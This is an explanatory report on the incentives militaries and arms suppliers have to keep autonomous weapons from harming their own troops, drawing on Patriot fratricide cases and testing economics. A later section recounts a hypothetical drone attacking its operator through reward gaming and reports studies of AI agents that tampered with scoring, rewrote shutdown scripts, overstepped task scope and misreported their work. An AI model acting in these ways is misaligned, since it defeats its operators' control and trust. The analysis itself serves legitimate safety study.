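# Do militaries and arms suppliers have enough reason to make autonomous weapons safe for their own side?

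## What autonomous weapons are, and why their safety is a question of incentives

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. "Operator" here means the person or unit that activates the weapon, supervises it or fights beside it. Some are defensive guns and missiles that shoot down incoming fire, and others are drones that search an area and attack whatever their software classifies as an enemy.

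Any such weapon can kill the people using it. An army that buys one seems to have strong reason to prevent this, and so does a company that hopes to sell it more. Whether those reasons are strong enough depends on who decides how carefully to design and test the weapon, what those people know, and what happens to them if it goes wrong. Most of the public evidence is American, and it may not apply to countries with weaker oversight or a war on their own soil.

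### The definitions, and the dispute over them

The definition above follows *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. The definition includes an interceptor that protects a ship from a salvo of missiles. The crew switches the system on, watches it and can stop it, but does not choose each target because the missiles arrive too fast. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

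A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has already selected. The directive's example is the "fire and forget" homing missile. A soldier picks a tank and fires, and the missile's seeker guides it the rest of the way. Human Rights Watch (2023) puts remotely operated armed drones in the same class. The missile counts as semi-autonomous partly because of how soldiers are required to fire it. Its seeker homes in on what it detects when it switches on, so the soldier has to fire so that only the chosen targets are likely to be in view. If a friendly vehicle drives into that view, the missile can hit it.

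The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to attack five tanks that a soldier has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to attack any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review that the directive requires for many autonomous ones, so a company or programme office in a hurry has a reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label.

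In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. In the debate that followed, a Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the definition of autonomous weapons as those that need no human input after activation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the 2012 version, had already pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The directive instead requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase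 has lacked a clear definition, and a Senate committee tried to supply one in June.

Other senators wanted to move the boundary. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would count as autonomous any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. Read literally, the "or" includes a system that only identifies targets and then waits for a person to choose, which the same bill also lists as semi-autonomous. The overlap is a limited problem because the bill's main safety requirements cover both kinds. Another bill in the U.S. Congress keeps the Pentagon's "select and engage". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for tightening the existing terms instead of replacing them. That seems right for this report, because its question requires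 a stable definition more than a perfect one.

Other governments use different terms for the human role. The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight", NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the "meaningful human control" that 42 states endorsed in September 2025. None of these phrases specifies how much testing a weapon needs.

### One drone, from the chip maker to the soldier

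For example, a squad might launch a small drone carrying a warhead to search a valley for a certain type of armoured vehicle and dive into one. This drone is autonomous because the squad chooses only the type of vehicle, not the specific vehicle to attack.

The supply chain begins with component suppliers, the companies that each sell a part of the weapon. One of these is a chip maker, which knows how often its processor fails at a given temperature. It may not know that the processor is going into a weapon, since the same part can go into cameras and farm machinery. If a bad chip sends one drone astray, the company may lose a customer at most.

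Another component supplier provides the vision model that tells hostile vehicles from friendly ones. Its engineers know which images they trained the model on and where it does badly, such as in snow or with vehicles under netting, but they know little about the valley. Their company could lose its contract or its reputation, and protecting one can endanger the other. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to lift its ban on their use in autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) quoted its view that frontier AI is "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such use would endanger troops as well as civilians, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in deploying autonomous weapons, but said the company's limits were "potentially putting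 our warfighters at risk". Both sides therefore appealed to the safety of soldiers. The Pentagon then took what Liang described as unprecedented coercive actions against the company. A supplier can evidently be more cautious than its buyer, and be punished for it, but a firm with no other large customer would find that harder.

The integrator assembles the drone's parts, writes the code that joins them and test-flies the drone on its own range. Nobody knows the whole drone better, including the failures left out of sales presentations. The integrator risks penalties if it delivers late and could lose the production order if a test goes badly. A fatal accident would hurt it too, but later and less certainly.

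The next party is the purchasing office, which writes the requirement, picks the integrator and has a large say in how much testing to pay for. It knows what the integrator reports and what the government's own tests show. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a new office of this sort in 2026, a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Officials in such a post answer for delays and overspending each year, but an accident that an extra test would have prevented may happen after they have moved on.

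The commander in the field knows where friendly troops are and how badly they need the drone, but learns about the drone itself from manuals, training and rumour. The U.S. Department of Defense requires senior commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design and testing, which they can do only if someone has told them what the testing covered. A commander risks the mission, a career and the lives of subordinates.

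The soldier, who risks being killed, knows what the control screen shows. Pentagon policy requires a screen that a trained operator can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and a clear way to switch functions off. But the integrator chose the warnings it displays years earlier.

The people who make an autonomous weapon have most of the knowledge about it, while troops near the front know the battlefield. Operational testing is the main way to combine what they know before a war does. In these tests, ordinary troops use the complete weapon under realistic conditions before it is fully fielded.

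### What "turning on the operators" can mean

People who warn that a weapon might turn on its operators can have quite different events in mind.

The simplest kind of failure is a malfunction, in which a fault in hardware, software or data makes the weapon's behaviour depart from what its designer specified. For example, a drone's navigation chip overheats, its estimate of its position drifts by two kilometres, and it searches the wrong valley and dives into a friendly column. Component suppliers and the integrator are best placed to prevent malfunctions.

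A drone can also work as designed and still attack its own side because its information is wrong. Suppose headquarters loads a map of friendly positions that is six hours old. The drone finds friendly vehicles where the map shows none, treats them as hostile and attacks, as its designers specified. Better chips would not prevent this error, but the people who update the map could, and so could those who decided that the drone should rely on it.

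The third possibility is that the weapon pursues its objective in a way the operator forbade. For example, engineers might train the drone's software in simulation and score it by the number of vehicles it destroys. If a drone that ignores a recall signal destroys more vehicles, training will reinforce ignoring the signal unless the engineers penalise it. This can happen when nothing is broken, and the drone's information may be perfect. If nobody wrote the prohibition into the specification, the drone is still following its specification. Software that plans how to reach a goal has much more scope for this behaviour than a missile that follows a few fixed rules. Schiff's bill addresses the problem by barring a system from widening its own limits without explicit human authorisation. The Pentagon already requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and requires a means of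 deactivating AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

An enemy can cause the same harm in a fourth way, by taking over the weapon through its radio link or through software tampered with in the supply chain. Feeding the drone false signals is closely related, and amounts to planting wrong information. A long record of safe flights is less reassuring against these attacks, because an opponent looks for the case that the testers missed.

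"Unintended behaviour" means any behaviour the operator did not want, whether or not the system departed from its specification. When it kills or wounds the operator's own or allied forces, it is called fratricide. The cause matters a great deal for incentives, because if a stale map or a badly chosen objective leads to a death, the supplier may still be able to say truthfully that its product met its specification.

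### Two arguments and a standard

Two problems that economists study could arise along this chain. The first is an externality, a harm or risk that a decision imposes on people other than the decision-maker. If the integrator skips a month of cold-weather trials, it saves money and the squad bears the added risk. An externality can persist even when everyone is fully informed, so the remedy is to make the decision-maker bear the loss, for instance through a warranty. The second is a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts for others but has different interests and better information. The purchasing office acts for the soldiers and the integrator acts for the purchasing office, and each knows things that those it acts for cannot easily check. The remedy is better information, such as results from a test that the seller does not control.

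The argument for trusting self-interest is that an unsafe weapon endangers its own users first. Civilians near a battlefield have no say in what the ministry buys, but soldiers belong to the same organisation as the buyer, and their generals were once junior officers. An army that fields a drone which attacks its own side loses troops and equipment, and the survivors stop using the drone. The military also buys from the same suppliers repeatedly, so a company that hides a defect puts later sales at risk. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that possible new revisions did not much worry him, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. The directive also supports this argument, since the Pentagon wrote those testing requirements for its own weapons.

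Critics can reply that a military's decisions are made by particular people, and that those who set the test budget are not those who stand beside the drone. Political leaders may want speed, a programme manager wants to keep to schedule, and a supplier wants the order. Each can act sensibly given those aims while the squad gets a weapon that nobody has tried in snow. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared a Pentagon moving "so fast" that it would not think through the consequences. Liang reported that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the independent office that oversees operational tests and reports to Congress. This is only a request, and the armed services also run their own tests, so it does not prove that weapons will go untested. But it suggests that concern for soldiers' safety does not automatically protect the budget for safety testing.

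Speed also matters, though, because troops without a working defence against enemy drones die while they wait for one. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, quoted in Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Officials have an obvious interest in talking this way, but delay does endanger troops, and a standard that ignored that danger would require endless testing. The U.S. Department of Defense similarly defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible risk. The phrase does not specify to whom those levels must be acceptable.

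In the rest of this report, incentives are adequate if they lead decision-makers to take as much care as they would if they bore all the harm and expense themselves, including the harm from delay. Suppose a further test would prevent expected harm H, its price is C, and troops would suffer harm D while they wait for it. The test is worth running when H is greater than C + D. A real official bears only a fraction of each, a, b and d respectively, and so compares aH with bC + dD.

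Suppose a test would prevent accident harm (H) of 50, at a price (C) of 10 and a loss from delay (D) of 20, all in a common unit. The test is worth running, since 50 exceeds 30. But an official who feels a fifth of the harm, the whole price and half the loss from delay compares 10 with 20 and skips it. If D is 60 instead, the test is no longer worth running. An official who dreads a scandal might still insist on it, because feeling half the harm, the whole price and none of the delay means comparing 25 with 10. Incentives can therefore produce too much caution as well as too little. If the shares a, b and d are equal, the official's comparison gives the right answer, however small those shares are. It can go wrong when budgets and deadlines weigh more heavily on the official than accidents do, or the other way round.

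## How a weapon comes to harm or disobey its own side

Whether another test is worth the money depends on what could go wrong and whether the test would have caught it. The best-documented accidents come from air defence, where armies have for decades let machines pick targets because people are too slow. Several involve the Patriot, a US Army system whose radar tracks aircraft and missiles and whose launchers fire interceptors at them. Hawley, who worked on the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, a person has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition.

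### A software fault: Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit by the investigative agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

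The computer's clock kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the computer converted that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. In binary, the digits of one tenth repeat forever, as those of one third do in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them off. This caused an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so its calculated time was about 0.34 seconds behind.

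A third of a second matters when the target covers more than a kilometre and a half in each second. After first detecting a Scud, the Patriot did not search the whole sky again. It calculated a small area where the missile ought to appear next, called the range gate, and discarded everything outside. The later the clock ran, the further the gate moved from the missile:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
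|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours. At Dhahran the shift was five times as large. The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but the audit's text gives 3,750 miles per hour, or roughly 1,680 metres per second. The gate would have been about 575 metres off at the lower speed, and the battery would still have missed.

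The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack, because its Patriot office had received Israeli data on 11 February showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. But they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long, and nobody used the Israeli figures to calculate when the system would stop working. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have cured the error by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

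The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so indifference does not explain the failure. The Army lacked information from the field. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, and their recordings revealed the error. The designers had also built the Patriot to fight aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to stay only a few hours in one place. A supplier could therefore have argued that the battery failed because the Army used it in a way that nobody had specified. An endurance test like the one the Army ran afterwards would have exposed the fault, whoever was to blame.

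### Wrong classification and too much trust: Iraq, 2003

The Scud killed the soldiers at Dhahran, and the Patriot only failed to protect them. Twelve years later Patriots killed three allied airmen directly.

On 22 March 2003, at the start of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists the computer's classification criteria among eight contributory factors. Its programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and they were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should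 have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had.

Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by answering a radio signal, through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), but the Tornado did not answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that the cockpit might not show certain power failures. The battery could also have asked for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited,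 the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The US investigation gave a shorter explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news item, Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The US and British findings are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. The British needed to fix their aircraft if the transponder was the problem, but the Americans also needed to fix the Patriot if the criteria and training were at fault too. As far as the British summary shows, the Patriot's software worked as specified, so on the American side this was unintended behaviour without a malfunction.

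Commanders reacted by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before firing. This created a new way to fire by mistake, because the computers stayed in automatic mode and could fire as soon as a launcher was ready. On 2 April, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

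In Central Command's version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile, the command centre agreed, and a second battery then separately reached the same conclusion. Each report made the others "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched. Because the two accounts differ, it remains unclear whether anyone meant to fire. On either account, involving more people added little protection because they all relied on Patriot radars and on each other. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone, although Hawley says an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer.

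The Patriot usually worked, and much of the reason it fired on friendly aircraft twice in a few weeks is that they far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the system a substantial success against Iraqi missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened defended areas and almost certainly stopped them. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies, among some 60 Patriot batteries, and the panel estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software misjudged only one observation in a million, three million observations would produce three false alarms, against nine real missiles. Crews who trusted every alarm would then be wrong a quarter of the time. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the actual rate of fratricide at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, or two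 in eleven. The panel concluded that the largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft.

Several people had foreseen this. The encrypted form of IFF had already performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that the problem never got enough support to be fixed properly. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted an Army briefing that blamed twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which operators became less skilled at tracking other aircraft. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, without success. His account of his own foresight deserves some skepticism. But the Science Board reached much the same conclusion, that crews had been trained to trust the software, and Hawley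 reports that an Army investigator told him the paper had predicted everything.

This suggests that danger to an army's own side may not make it careful in time, although the danger did make the military react. After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units fired no more missiles in that campaign. The Army added checks to the chain of command and taught trainees to question the computer. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that similar incidents kept occurring in operational tests of new Patriot software.

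The problem extends across different systems and generations of equipment. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, but nobody died.

### A gun that swung round: Lohatlha, 2007

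On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during a training exercise at Lohatlha in the Northern Cape. The official findings do not support the idea that this was a robot weapon running amok, though people still cite the accident as an example.

The weapon was a twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikon. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports the account that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave to parliament. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. It then swung left and fired along the line. All eight guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrel and clamps it in place, rather than in electric mode, which has computerised safety limits.

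The number of shots in the burst and its duration are in doubt. Lekota said one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That would be at least 120 shots a second, more than ten times what such a barrel can fire. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gave a more plausible figure of eight shells in two seconds.

The software came under suspicion within days. The technology site ITWeb interviewed Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South African air defence artillery in the 1990s. Young said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in that period. He had also heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned against fully automatic control of this model, and that South Africa, under an arms embargo, had automated the guns without the company's involvement. He said programmes were often rushed because funding came one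 year at a time, and he would not be surprised if someone had taken shortcuts in approving the upgrades.

In January 2008, the board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the selector lever of the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that the minister said the manufacturer had neither told South Africa about this nor explained how to maintain the part. The board wanted a redesign and a new operational test before the army accepted the guns again. The police investigation likewise found neither a software fault nor negligence.

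Young disputed the part about negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to have lacked end-stops, physical barriers that stop it from turning beyond a safe arc and cut its power if it starts to. This criticism is stronger than his first because it does not depend on software. A broken pin explains why the gun turned, and missing end-stops would explain why it could turn far enough to hit its neighbours.

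The mechanical explanation is much more likely on the available evidence, because the gun was in manual mode and a fifth of the fleet had the same damage. But outsiders have had to rely on the government's account. The government had an interest in a finding that blamed an unnamed foreign manufacturer, and the opposition was still demanding publication of the full report in a later statement, Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. If the minister was right about the earlier failure abroad, the company that held the most useful safety information in this case had already sold the guns.

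### Lost links, jamming, false signals and tampered parts

Both Patriot shootings involved missing or false information, and neither required enemy action. An enemy can deliberately make such problems worse.

Hills, distance or crowded frequencies can break the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and an enemy can jam the link with radio noise. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do if it loses the link. If it continues its mission, the operator can no longer call it off. If it flies home, an enemy with a jammer can send a whole attack back where it came from, perhaps with live warheads. If it circles until the link returns, it uses up its battery. Jamming is also one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy, because a drone that needs no link can keep going when the link is cut, but the operator then loses the last chance to correct a mistake.

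False signals are harder to notice than missing ones. A counterfeit navigation signal can make a drone's software place it several kilometres from its true position while every instrument on board appears normal. A weapon can also mistake a friend whose transmitter has failed for an enemy, as happened with the Tornado, or mistake an enemy who copies the right identification reply for a friend. If designers require stronger proof that a target is friendly, they reduce the second error but increase the first.

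Somebody in the supply chain could also alter a chip or software so that it behaves normally until a certain date, place or signal triggers the change. Testers would have to guess the trigger, and even after an accident the tampering might be mistaken for a common defect. There is little public evidence on how often any of this has led to fratricide, because attackers do not reveal their methods and victims have reason to hide that the methods worked.

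### The drone that attacked its operator, and why it never existed

Many people who worry about AI have in mind a different failure from these, in which a weapon disobeys because disobeying helps it achieve its objective.

The best-known example is a story that a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told at a conference in 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater reported it as a simulated test in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, written for the Royal Aeronautical Society. In the story, an AI-controlled drone has to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator gives final permission for each strike. The drone has learned in training that destroying the sites is the preferred result, and when the operator refuses permission, it attacks the operator. The engineers then train the drone not to kill its operator, and it destroys the communication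 tower instead.

None of this happened, in a simulation or anywhere else. After the story spread around the world, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation. "This was a hypothetical thought experiment," she said, according to *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023). The story is therefore not evidence that drones behave this way, but it does describe a mechanism that one can check with a little arithmetic.

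In reinforcement learning, software tries out many behaviours, usually in simulation, and training strengthens those that earn a high score. Suppose a simulated mission has ten missile sites, each worth 10 points, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores 60. One that ignores the operator scores 100, so training favours disobedience, though nobody wanted this. The engineers can deduct points for each order ignored. If they deduct 5, a disobedient drone still scores 80, and obeying scores higher only if they deduct more than 10. But a drone that prevents the orders from arriving still scores 100, because it has not ignored any, as in the communication tower example.

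A better rule would give points only for strikes that the operator approved. The drone would then gain nothing by cutting the link, but it could still score more by getting more strikes approved. If its software also writes the target reports the operator relies on, it could do this by making doubtful targets look certain. With eight approvals instead of six, it would score 80. Engineers can close this gap too, but only if they anticipate it.

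This can happen only if the score omits something the operator cares about and the software finds an action that exploits the omission. A drone trained in a simulation without operators or radio towers has no chance to learn that attacking them raises its score, so the colonel's story is far-fetched for simple software of that kind. It is less far-fetched for software that plans using general knowledge of the world, as large language models can, because such software may work out that a person or a transmitter is in the way without ever having practised.

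### AI agents that exceed their instructions

Most evidence about this sort of planning software comes from AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running programs and editing files. Two experiments from 2025 measured how often these agents got around their instructions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the first in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave agents programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 per cent. When asked to make a program run faster, for instance, it might tamper with the timer. On a larger set, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs, under 1 per cent. In the first set the model could see exactly how the scoring worked, which gave it much more to exploit. Because the rate varies so much between sets of tasks, no single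 rate should be quoted as a property of the model.

The second experiment bears more directly on whether an operator can stop a weapon. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research (2025) had agents solve simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would cause a script to shut the computer down. The model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, for example by rewriting the script. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

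The larger figure is weak evidence of disobedience, because the agent had instructions to finish the problems but none to accept being switched off. It may have treated the script as just an obstacle. The smaller figure is more serious because the agent had been told to accept being switched off. No army would accept a stop button that failed seven times in a hundred. However, the researchers designed the situation to bring out this behaviour, and the agent had access to the script that was meant to stop it. It could not have reached a stop control on a separate circuit.

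Those models are old by now, but newer ones still have the problem. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). One tested honesty, and the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. The other tested what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model would continue with a task without asking permission, and would sometimes use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety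 Concerns*, 2026).

These comparisons with an earlier model do not show how often either one misbehaved. They are relevant to weapons because Zeff also reported that the new model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. It had become better at carrying out a mission without becoming better at respecting the mission's limits, and a buyer who tested only how well it carried out the mission would have seen an improvement. The two faults also make each other worse, because an operator who gets a false report does not know that anything needs correcting.

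### How far this applies to the weapons in use

Most current weapons run much narrower software than these agents. A typical attack drone may combine an image classifier, which attaches labels such as "tank" to what the camera records, with separate code for steering and for releasing the weapon. The classifier can mislabel a friendly vehicle, but it cannot rewrite the code that receives a recall order, and it does not make plans that a recall order could interfere with. The rates of 7 and 30 per cent therefore do not apply to such a weapon.

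The more general lesson about objectives does carry over, and it doesn't depend on evidence from AI agents. The Patriot's programmers set criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile, and a Tornado met them. The computer applied the criteria as written to an aircraft that the programmers had not meant them to cover. Narrow software can fail this way, without anything resembling scheming, whenever its criteria are too broad for the place where troops use it.

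The experiments on agents are directly relevant when a weapon's software is given a mission in general terms and works out the steps itself, perhaps by directing several drones or choosing where to search. A planner that extends its search beyond the area the commander set is roughly like an agent that uses a tool on a computer without permission. The models in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon are of this general-purpose kind. How often such a planner would overstep in a weapon is unknown, because it depends on the training, the limits built into the rest of the system and whether the planner can change or bypass those limits.

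No fielded weapon is publicly documented to have attacked its operators, or evaded their control, because doing so served its objective. The known accidents, including those with US Navy drone boats in trials in 2025, have more ordinary explanations. That is reassuring about the past, when few weapons had software capable of such behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem because militaries keep many investigations secret and often cannot determine the cause themselves. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed in the 2003 shootings, even though those involved large, crewed systems with radar and radio records. A small drone that ignored a recall order because training had rewarded it for doing so would look, from the ground, just like one with a broken receiver. Investigators could tell the two apart only with a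 record of which signals arrived and what the software did with them.

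## What militaries gain and lose by testing

A good record helps investigators after an accident, but an army would rather find the fault before it uses the weapon in combat. That requires testing, which takes money and time. How much testing would an army pay for if it considered only its own interests?

### The case for trusting self-interest

An army that cared only about winning would still test its weapons, because unreliable weapons lose battles. Many faults that endanger an army's own soldiers also make its weapons less effective against the enemy. A drone that cannot tell two kinds of armoured vehicle apart will sometimes attack a friendly one and sometimes fly past a hostile one, and a test that reveals one of these mistakes will usually reveal the other.

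Fratricide also kills trained people, who are the hardest thing for an army to replace. A factory can build another drone in days, but a good sergeant or pilot takes years to train. The survivors stop trusting the weapon. After the second Patriot shooting of 2003, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, which left the Army with costly interceptors that its crews could not launch on their own judgment. Distrust is worse for autonomous weapons, because armies buy them so that nobody has to guide them. If soldiers insist on supervising such a weapon's every move, or leave it in the truck, the army has paid for autonomy it does not use.

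This incentive to test should hold for a dictatorship as well as a democracy, because it doesn't depend on law, ethics or a free press. This is true provided that the people who decide on the testing also lose something when the soldiers do.

But self-interest is a reason to run a test only when the benefits go to whoever pays for it, and a test of effectiveness does not always measure safety. The Patriot would have earned a perfect score in 2003 on a test that counted only enemy missiles stopped, even though it killed three allied airmen in the same weeks.

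### When a buyer stops testing

A simple example shows how much testing a buyer's self-interest can justify. Suppose a new drone has an 8 per cent risk of one serious failure during its time in service, such as an attack on a friendly column. Each round of testing and repair halves the risk and costs $1.2 million, including the cost of delaying the drone's deployment. A failure would cost the buyer $50 million in lost equipment, investigations and replacements. Other people, including the soldiers hit, their families, allied units and nearby civilians, would bear a further $150 million in costs.

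The buyer gains from another round as long as the round reduces its expected loss by more than the round costs:

| Round | Risk before and after | Expected saving to the buyer ($ million) | Expected saving to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% to 4% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4% to 2% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2% to 1% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1% to 0.5% | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The buyer pays for the first round, which saves it $2 million, but declines the second, which would save it only $1 million, so it fields the drone with a 4 per cent risk of failure. Counting everyone's losses, the second and third rounds are also worth running, and testing should stop when the risk reaches 1 per cent. Those two extra rounds would cost $2.4 million and save $6 million, of which $4.5 million would go to people other than the buyer, which is the externality described at the start of the report.

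The buyer in this example tests the drone and halves the risk, as the self-interest argument predicts. It would also pay for the third round if it counted more than $120 million of the $200 million harm as its own loss, because that round costs $1.2 million and removes one percentage point of risk. If $80 million of the harm to others falls on the army's own soldiers, and the buyer treats their deaths as its own loss, it counts $130 million and runs all three rounds. Much therefore depends on whether a purchasing office counts soldiers' lives in this way when it sets a test budget.

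The figures are invented, and the steady halving is the most doubtful part. A real round of testing may find nothing, or find a problem worse than anyone suspected. A real buyer also would not know that the risk is 8 per cent, since it tests partly to find that out.

### What delay does to the answer

Part of the price of each round is that troops get the weapon later. The table shows what happens to the same drone as that price changes:

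| Cost of a round, including delay ($ million) | What the buyer does | What is best counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 rounds, 2% risk left | 4 rounds, 0.5% risk left |
| 1.2 | 1 round, 4% risk left | 3 rounds, 1% risk left |
| 2.4 | No testing, 8% risk left | 2 rounds, 2% risk left |
| 5.0 | No testing, 8% risk left | 1 round, 4% risk left |
| 9.0 | No testing, 8% risk left | No testing, 8% risk left |

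As delay gets more expensive, the right amount of testing falls, and at the bottom of the table the buyer is right to skip testing altogether. At the costs in between, the buyer gives up on testing long before it should. If the cost of delay doubles from $1.2 million to $2.4 million, this buyer fields the drone untested, although two rounds of testing would still be worthwhile.

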